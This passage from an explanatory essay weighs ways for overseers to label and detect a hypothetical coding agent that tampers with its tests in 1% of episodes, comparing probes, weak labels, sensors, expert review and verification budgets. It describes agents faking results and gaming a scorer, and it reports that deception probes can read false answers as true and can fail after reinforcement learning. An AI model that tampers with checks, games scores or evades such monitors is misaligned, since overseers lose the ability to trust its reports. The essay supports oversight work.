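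An overseer who uses labels for easy questions should therefore change the model as little as possible and include the hardest questions that people can still judge reliably.

### Features that stand out more than truth

All these questions come from ordinary tests, which may overstate how well the method works. *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) introduces harder tests. It compares several methods that use no labels with an easy-to-hard method, a probe trained on simple statements about which of two numbers is larger.

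The first challenge is a feature that is more salient to the model than truth. Canavan and colleagues gave models pairs of solutions to maths problems, one right and one wrong, and added a remark that a character agreed with one of them, chosen at random. The accuracy of most methods fell by more than 10 percentage points. Extra punctuation in one solution usually lowered accuracy by less than 5 points, and a change of tense by less than 2.

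Political leaning was a stronger distraction. On prompts about whether political statements were factually correct, the easy-to-hard probe and nearly all the other methods gave answers that matched the statements' political leaning better than their accuracy. Labels on statements about the sizes of numbers could hardly have prevented this, because those statements have no political leaning for a probe to learn to ignore. A coding agent's work might have similarly distracting features, such as tidy code or a confident final report.

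Easy labels did better on the second challenge, an unbalanced dataset. The task was to tell malicious sequences of computer commands from safe ones. When 99% or 100% of the training sequences were safe, no method that used them scored above 0.75. The easy-to-hard probe was trained only on comparisons of numbers, so the imbalance didn't affect it, and it scored 0.87 on a model with 70 billion parameters. That is encouraging for an overseer whose agent tampers in only 1% of episodes. But on a model with 8 billion parameters the probe scored only 0.67, and an overseer without any known malicious examples would have no direct way to tell which result to expect.

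For the third challenge, Canavan and colleagues mixed maths problems with statements of political values, which have no factually correct answer. A good method would give the political statements middling scores, but every method was about as confident about politics as about maths, or not much less. In a post about the study, they report that one method that used no labels marked all the politically liberal answers as correct. The invented agent's work would also include questions with no correct answer, for instance when a customer's request is too vague for anyone to say whether the program meets it.

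Two remedies helped in some cases but not reliably. One was to combine many probes in the hope that some track the truth. The other was to use the unlabelled hard cases to find candidate features and the easy labels to choose between them. The study did not test methods that fine-tune the whole model, and its mixture of maths and politics is rather artificial, so other techniques may work better.

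### Hard questions with known answers

Even a difficult benchmark question has an answer that somebody knows, or nobody could mark it. A college physics question is hard for a 3rd-grader but not for the physicist who wrote it. The benchmark therefore can't show whether a model is reporting the truth (a direct translator) or what well-informed people believe (a human simulator), because the answers are nearly always the same. If the official answers contain a few mistakes, the benchmark even slightly favours the human simulator.

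Hase and colleagues accept that their results may not extend to questions nobody can answer reliably, such as unsolved scientific problems. The Alignment Research Center makes a related point about simple test problems, such as a small grid world in which a robber may push a diamond away from the cameras. It expects ordinary training to work on these, because learning to model the human observer would be no easier than learning the truth. Success on them would be weak evidence that the same training would work on a system for which predicting human opinion is easier.

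Among the other experiments, those by Mallen and colleagues separate truth from the model's own output, and those by Canavan and colleagues separate it from political leaning and from the opinion of a character in the prompt. These tests are useful for showing that a particular distraction makes a method fail, but people know the truth in all of them, so they can't show that a method will work where every expert is mistaken.

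In real use, a failure may also go unnoticed. The overseer uses easy labels because the hard cases have none, and so can't check the detector on those cases. Canavan and colleagues give the example of searching for lawbreaking by AIs that humans would miss. In that search, a detector that doesn't work would report very little.

### Whether models represent truth in one way

Defenders of the method can reply that the gap between easy and hard questions may not matter if a model represents truth in one consistent way. The same internal activity that marks "2 + 2 = 4" as true would then also mark a true statement that no person could check, and easy labels would be enough to identify that activity. Hase and colleagues suggest a similar explanation for their own results.

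*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2026) tested the idea with five kinds of truth: definitions, facts about the world, logic, facts within fiction, and ethics. Probes trained on any one kind worked well on the others, so the five kinds apparently have something in common inside the model, which is good evidence for the reply.

But the probes did barely better than chance on two kinds of falsehood, with an AUROC of about 0.55. In one, the model changed its answer to a science or mathematics question to agree with a user who claimed expertise. In the other, the model was prompted to pretend to be dishonest, so a false statement was the expected one. A probe trained on this second kind had an AUROC of about 0.28 on the ordinary kinds of truth, which means it usually scored false statements as more truthful than true ones.

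A probe trained on all the kinds together did well on all of them. So there was a general signal of truth, but finding it took labels from cases where the truth differs from what is expected, and a set of easy questions lacks those labels.

*LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* (2026) used the same prompt format to compare lying with agreeing to a user's false claim, and found more overlap between the two. Across twelve models, 40–87% of the components most important for one were also among the most important for the other. The paper attributes an earlier finding of limited overlap to differences in prompt format. Still, within the shared components the two signals had similarities of 0.43 to 0.81, where 1 means identical, so a probe for one would be an imperfect guide to the other.

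In *The Truth Was Never Gone*, Jayabahu (2026) had language models play a game in which they received a secret value of 0 or 1 and earned rewards for telling it truthfully to an ally and falsely to a rival. In conversations with the ally, the labels fitted both "the true value" and "the answer the task calls for". For one model that always lied to rivals, a probe trained only on ally conversations scored 0.006 on rival conversations, which is almost perfectly wrong. A probe trained on both kinds of conversation scored 1.000.

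The truth could still be read, but training a probe on the ally's conversations alone was not enough to find it. This result calls for some caution because the prompt stated the secret value and the second probe had about twice as many training examples. The reversal also didn't happen every time. In two models that gave rivals the same answer whatever the secret was, the ally-only probe still scored 0.815 and 0.969. An overseer with labels only from the ally's side couldn't have known which result to expect.

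The evidence supports a weaker version of the reply. Models have signals of truth that cover many subjects, and overseers can often find them using labels on easy questions. The signals are least dependable when a model has some reason to give an untrue answer, which is when an overseer would most want to use them.

### Work from before reinforcement learning

The definition based on timing is meant to avoid the jump in difficulty. Before developers start rewarding a model for good measurements, training gives it no incentive to fake them. If all the measurements show success in an episode from that period, the overseer can treat the episode as a real positive, even if the task is too hard for a person to check.

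These labels are almost free, since they come from saved logs. If the company has also kept a copy of the early model, it can run that copy on new tasks to produce more labels. An overseer who rents an agent from another company probably has neither the logs nor the copy.

The labels depend on an assumption about training rather than on anyone's judgement of the work. An early model can make an honest mistake that passes weak tests, as the doubling program does. It may also have been trained on a lot of text about people cheating on tests, and may sometimes imitate them. It will fail at many tasks that the later agent can do, so the trusted set will again have too few of the hardest tasks.

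Further training also changes how the model represents truth. Ying and colleagues compared models before and after the training that turns them into chat assistants, which involves more than reinforcement learning. In two of the early models, probes trained on ordinary truths detected false agreement with a user with an AUROC of 0.74. In the finished versions of the same models, newly trained probes scored 0.62 and 0.59. Testing the method on the early models would therefore have overstated how well it works on the models people use.

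Jayabahu cites a more direct result from Taufeeque and colleagues (2026), who studied probes for deception. After four models went through reinforcement learning on tasks with automatically checkable answers, the probes' average score on unfamiliar material fell to 0.376, although nobody had trained the models to evade the probes. The scores varied widely, so some probes may still have worked well.

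The overseer must then choose between keeping an old probe and training a new one on fresh easy cases. Jayabahu compared the two on one model under 14 different sets of instructions. New probes scored from 0.080 to 1.000 on conversations with rivals, while a single old probe never scored below 0.875. With one set of instructions, both probes scored perfectly on conversations with the ally, but the new one scored 0.080 with rivals and the old one 0.986. These results favour keeping the old probe, but the experiment changed only the instructions. A probe saved from before reinforcement learning would also have to keep working after training changed the model itself.

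## Dividing a labelling budget among sources

An overseer can split the budget among several sources. Sensor readings and easy questions are cheap enough to collect by the thousand, and the overseer can use a few verified episodes to find where the cheap labels are wrong. The best way to combine them depends on whether the overseer wants to train a detector or estimate how often tampering occurs.

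### Training on weak labels, then on good ones

Labels with many mistakes can still be useful for training, because a capable model may already have most of the abilities the labels are meant to train. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2024) trained strong models on labels from much weaker ones and measured how far this closed the performance gap between the weak model and a strong model trained on true labels.

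On language tasks, GPT-4 trained on labels from a model at roughly GPT-2's level recovered about half the performance gap between that model and a GPT-4 trained on correct labels. Rewarding GPT-4 for confidence in its own predictions raised this to nearly 80%. But when predicting which chatbot answer people would prefer, models usually recovered only about 10%. This is discouraging because, of the three tasks tested, that one is the closest to judging an agent's work.

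Burns and colleagues didn't ask whether some of the money would be better spent on a few good labels. Mallen and Belrose (2024), in *Balancing Label Quantity and Quality for Scalable Elicitation*, priced good labels at $1 and weak ones at $0.10, and tried different ways of dividing a budget between them. The weak labels came from a language model with half a billion parameters. They trained a model with 8 billion parameters first on the weak labels and then on a separate set of good ones. Averaged over five sets of questions, the results fell into three regimes:

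| Budget | Best purchase | Why |
|---|---|---|
| $64 or less | Weak labels only | The budget is too small for training to level off even on weak labels |
| $256 to just under $1,024 | Many weak labels and some good ones | Weak labels stop helping before the money runs out |
| $1,024 or more | Good labels only | There are enough good labels to train on those alone |

The boundaries are approximate, since Mallen and Belrose tested no budget between $64 and $256. In a related comparison on three of the sets, the best mix at $257 was about 90% weak labels by number, and these took roughly half the money. At $1,025 the best mix was still 30% weak labels, but they took only about 4% of the money. Accuracy rose from 70% at $65 to 77% at $257, 82% at $1,025 and 87% at $4,097.

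Putting two labelled examples before each question, in both training and testing, raised accuracy from 70% to 75% with a $65 labelling budget. The gain was smaller at higher budgets and zero at $257. Whether the two examples had good or weak labels hardly mattered, although the quality of the training labels mattered a lot.

Larger models needed fewer labels. On a broad set of exam questions, even 1,024 good labels didn't reliably bring out what the 8-billion-parameter model knew, but 256 brought out most of what a 70-billion-parameter model knew. GPT-4o-mini reached 92% accuracy with ten examples, the fewest OpenAI's training service accepted. Mallen and Belrose call this weak evidence, partly because they couldn't train GPT-4o-mini the same way as the others.

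Mallen and Belrose set the price of one good label at a notional $1 and expect real ones to cost far more. Their thresholds are therefore numbers of labels, and the hypothetical overseer's regime depends on which source counts as good. The $50,000 would buy 1,000 expert labels, which is near the top of the mixed regime, but only 100 verified episodes, which falls in the untested gap between the mixed regime and the one where weak labels alone are best.

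These thresholds are only a rough guide for detecting tampering. Mallen and Belrose used questions with two possible answers and evenly balanced test sets, whereas the invented agent tampers in 1% of episodes. They also didn't study how to reach more than 99% accuracy, which is the range that matters when 99% of the work is honest. The prices leave out the 8,000 correct labels they used to train the weak model, and an overseer whose weak labels come from a trained model would need a source of similar labels.

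### Deciding which weak labels to believe

Later work tries to use weak labels only where they help. *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) trains a classifier to predict which questions the strong model can already answer, then keeps the model's own answers to those and uses weak labels for the rest. *Trust Functions* (2026) predicts whether each weak label is correct, and reports results almost as good as training on true labels. But it learns to make these predictions from examples with true labels, so the overseer still needs a trusted set.

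Weak labels can also be correct but incomplete. In *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (2025), people with narrow expertise can't pick the right answer to a question that spans several fields, but they can rule out one of the wrong answers. The paper shows how to estimate a model's accuracy from many such labels and how to combine them with a few ordinary labels.

Anthropic gave the training problem to a team of Claude agents. According to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers*, two human researchers spent seven days on the most promising existing methods and recovered 23% of the gap between two small models. After five more days, the agents had recovered 97%, at a cost of about $18,000. The agents could submit their ideas to a server that scored them using true labels, so this search for better uses of weak labels still relied on trusted ones. Anthropic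 also found the agents gaming the score in ways it hadn't expected, and The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task* reports that the gain vanished in production.

Simply mixing sources also faces a theoretical objection. *Limitations of refinement methods for weak to strong generalization* (2025) considers a model trained on two biased sources, meaning their errors don't average out. In general, no weighting of the two will lead the model to the right answer, even with unlimited data. The overseer therefore needs at least one source without systematic errors on the cases that matter.

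### Correcting a cheap judge's average

Prediction-powered inference makes cheap labels safe to use for estimating a rate by measuring their errors. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023) developed it in *Prediction-Powered Inference* for scientists with a few careful measurements and many machine predictions.

Let y be 1 if an episode is tampered and 0 if it is honest, and let f be a cheap judge's verdict on the same episode. Over any set of episodes, the average of y equals the average of f plus the average of y − f. The overseer can afford to calculate the average of f over all N episodes, but has to estimate the average of y − f from n trusted ones:

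```
estimate  =  (average of f over N episodes)  +  (average of y − f over n trusted episodes)

variance  ≈  Var(f) / N  +  Var(y − f) / n
```

The judge's errors cancel on average, so the estimate is unbiased however bad the judge is, provided that the trusted episodes are a random sample of the same work and the overseer did not use their labels to build the judge. The variance is the sum of two parts because the two averages come from (nearly) separate samples. With N in the tens of thousands, the first part is tiny, so the judge's benefit depends on whether Var(y − f) is smaller than Var(y), which would replace it if there were no judge.

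Take the hidden sensor from earlier as the judge. It catches 80% of the invented agent's tampering and wrongly flags 1% of honest episodes, so it flags 1.79% of all episodes. The difference y − f is 1 for missed tampering (0.2% of episodes), −1 for false flags (0.99%), and 0 for everything else. Its variance is about 0.0118, while the variance of y is 0.0099. With 100 verified episodes, the correction therefore makes the estimate worse:

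| Method | Standard deviation of the estimated base rate |
|---|---|
| 100 verified episodes alone | 0.99 percentage points |
| Sensor's average with the correction | 1.09 percentage points |
| Same, with the sensor's readings multiplied by 0.44 | 0.80 percentage points |

The sensor is wrong in 1.19% of episodes, but only 1% of episodes are tampered, so averaging out its errors takes more labels than averaging out the tampering itself. The remedy, shown in the last row, is to multiply f by a factor λ everywhere in the estimate. When N is much larger than n, the best λ is the covariance of y and f divided by the variance of f, which is 0.44 here. The estimate stays unbiased for any fixed λ, and at λ = 0 it ignores the sensor.

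With the best λ, the share of trusted labels the overseer saves is about the square of the correlation between y and f. Gao, Sicilia and Shi use this squared correlation in *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) to rank automatic measures of translation quality by how much human work they save. When tampering and flags are both rare, the squared correlation is close to the share of tampering caught multiplied by the share of flags that are right. For the sensor, this gives 0.80 × 0.45 = 0.36, close to the exact figure of 0.35. So 65 verified episodes with the sensor are worth about as much as 100 without it.

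An overseer has to estimate λ from the trusted labels. *No Free Lunch* (Mani, Xu and colleagues, 2025) shows that when there are few of them, the tuned method can do worse than the trusted labels alone. For data that follow a bell curve, it helps only if the correlation is at least 1/√(n − 2), or about 0.1 for 100 labels. The sensor's correlation of 0.59 is well above that, but rare tampering doesn't follow a bell curve. In the 37% of samples that contain no tampered episode, the estimated λ is zero, and the method gives a base rate of exactly 0% with a margin of error of zero. That estimate isn't credible, and the 3/n rule from earlier is a better guide.

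### How little a weaker judge can save

Many overseers would use an AI as the cheap judge, since it can read every transcript. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, proved a limit on how much this can save. It applies under these conditions:

- the true outcome and the judge's verdict are both yes or no
- the trusted labels are for cases drawn independently at random, not chosen in the light of earlier results
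- the estimate is unbiased and treats the judge as a black box
- the judge agrees with the truth at least half the time, but no more often than the judged model succeeds at its task

The squared correlation is then at most one half, so the judge can at most double the value of each trusted label, however many verdicts it gives.

The reason is clear when failures are rare. The invented agent tampers in 1,000 episodes, so a judge that meets the last condition makes at least 1,000 mistakes. At best, it catches all the tampering and raises 1,000 false flags. Half its flags are then right, which gives 1.0 × 0.5 = 0.5. The hidden sensor is also within the limit, since it agrees with the truth in 98.8% of episodes and the agent is honest in 99%.

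A high agreement rate therefore doesn't guarantee a large saving, but the limit on the saving is higher for a better judge. Dorner and colleagues put the limit at 2/ε for a judge that makes ε times as many mistakes as the model it judges, where ε is below 1. Cutting the sensor's false-alarm rate from 1% to 0.1% would make 100 verified episodes worth about 340.

In Dorner and colleagues' experiments on exam questions and chatbot comparisons, yes-or-no judges stayed below the factor of two except when leading models of the time judged a much weaker one. They accept that the limit need not hold where checking work is much easier than doing it, which may be true of some code, as with proofs a computer can check.

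Another way to get around the limit is to choose which cases to send for costly labels. Angelopoulos, Eisenstein and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-Optimal Active AI Model Evaluation*, derive the best rule for choosing when to use an expensive rater alongside a cheap one. As in active testing, cases are sent to the expensive rater more often where the cheap rater is likely to be wrong, and always where it is very unreliable. In one comparison of two chatbots, this rule gave the same precision as expensive labels alone for about 40% of the budget.

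But the "expensive" rater in that comparison was an AI answering ten times, so the saving was in the cost of predicting a better AI's opinion. The researchers also learned the rule's settings from similar comparisons. When they had none, they bought expensive labels for the first 200 cases. The hypothetical overseer would pay $100,000 to verify that many episodes.

### A gap that neither method can fill

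Weak-to-strong training and prediction-powered inference both get more out of the trusted labels an overseer already has, but neither makes up for kinds of cases that those labels don't cover. The overlap condition described earlier applies to both.

Suppose the overseer corrects the hidden sensor using only easy episodes, none of them tampered. The trusted labels then reveal the sensor's false alarms but none of its misses. If the false-alarm rate on easy episodes is also 1%, the estimated base rate settles at 1.79% − 1%, or 0.79%. This estimate omits the 200 tampered episodes that the sensor missed, and buying more easy labels would narrow the margin of error without correcting the omission.

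The same thing happens if the trusted labels come from experts who all approve an episode with an altered log. The sensor might correctly flag that episode, but the correction would then count the flag as a mistake. Training the detector on the trusted labels would lead it to ignore the flag.

### One way to spend the $50,000

The following plan for the invented agent uses the sources to check one another. It assumes that in-depth verification is always right and that experts wrongly flag 5% of honest work.

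| Purchase | Cost |
|---|---|
| Hidden sensor on all 100,000 episodes | $20,000 |
| In-depth verification of 30 random flagged episodes | $15,000 |
| 200 expert labels, on 180 random unflagged episodes and 20 of the verified ones | $10,000 |
| In-depth verification of up to 10 unflagged episodes that the experts flag | $5,000 |

The sensor flags 1,790 episodes, 800 of them tampered. Of the 30 flagged episodes that are verified, about 13 should be tampered and 17 honest, which gives an estimate of 13/30 × 1,790, or about 780 tampered episodes among those flagged. The verified episodes also show how often the sensor's flags are right.

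The other 98,210 episodes include the 200 tampered ones that the sensor missed. Verifying 30 of the 98,210 in depth would probably find no tampering, which would show only that no more than about 9,300 were tampered with. Experts can review 180 for less money. They will wrongly flag about nine, and the last purchase pays for an investigator to settle those cases.

The experts need checking too, so the overseer mixes 20 verified episodes, 13 tampered and seven honest, with the ones the experts label, without saying which they are. Suppose the experts catch nine of the 13 tampered episodes, or about 70%. Their 180 labels then provide about as much evidence as 126 perfect labels. If the experts find no tampering in the unflagged episodes they label, the overseer can be 95% confident that fewer than about 2,300 of all the unflagged episodes are tampered.

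The plan compares with some alternatives as follows. The last two rows take the experts' 70% catch rate as known.

| Plan for the $50,000 | Tampered episodes confirmed, on average | Standard deviation of the estimated base rate |
|---|---|---|
| 100 random episodes verified | 1 | 1.0 percentage point |
| Sensor, then 30 flagged and 30 unflagged episodes verified | 13 | 0.82 percentage points |
| Expert labels on about 640 random episodes, with every flag verified | 4 | 0.47 percentage points |
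| Sensor, verification and experts, as above | 14 | 0.43 percentage points |

The sensor hardly improves on experts backed by verification for estimating the base rate. Its main benefit is the number of confirmed cases it provides, which are useful for training a detector and for testing the experts. Without a sensor, the overseer would have had no tampered episodes to put in the experts' pile. The last two figures are also optimistic, because nine catches out of 13 are consistent with a true catch rate of about 40% to 90%. The experts may do worse still on the unflagged episodes, since tampering that gets past the sensor could also be harder for people to see.

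Several things would change the split. If the labels will be used as training examples, more of the money should go to flagged episodes, as explained earlier. If the experts miss most of the planted cases, the money for further expert labels should go to in-depth verification instead. The sensor probably wouldn't be worth buying if the agent had completed only 1,000 episodes, because it would cost $20 an episode, or if developers had already trained the agent on the sensor's readings.

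Spending the money in stages therefore makes sense. Verifying ten flags would cost $5,000 and show whether the sensor works at all. If none of the ten involved tampering, the sensor would be much worse than assumed, and the overseer would still have $25,000 to spend differently.

The plan still doesn't cover any trick that fools both the sensor and the experts. If 100 episodes contained such a trick, the overseer would need to verify about 2,900 unflagged episodes, at a cost of nearly $1.5 million, to have a 95% chance of finding at least one of the 100. Constructed cases are a much cheaper partial check. For the price of two verified episodes, the overseer could build 500 cases, including some with altered logs, and see which ones the sensor misses.
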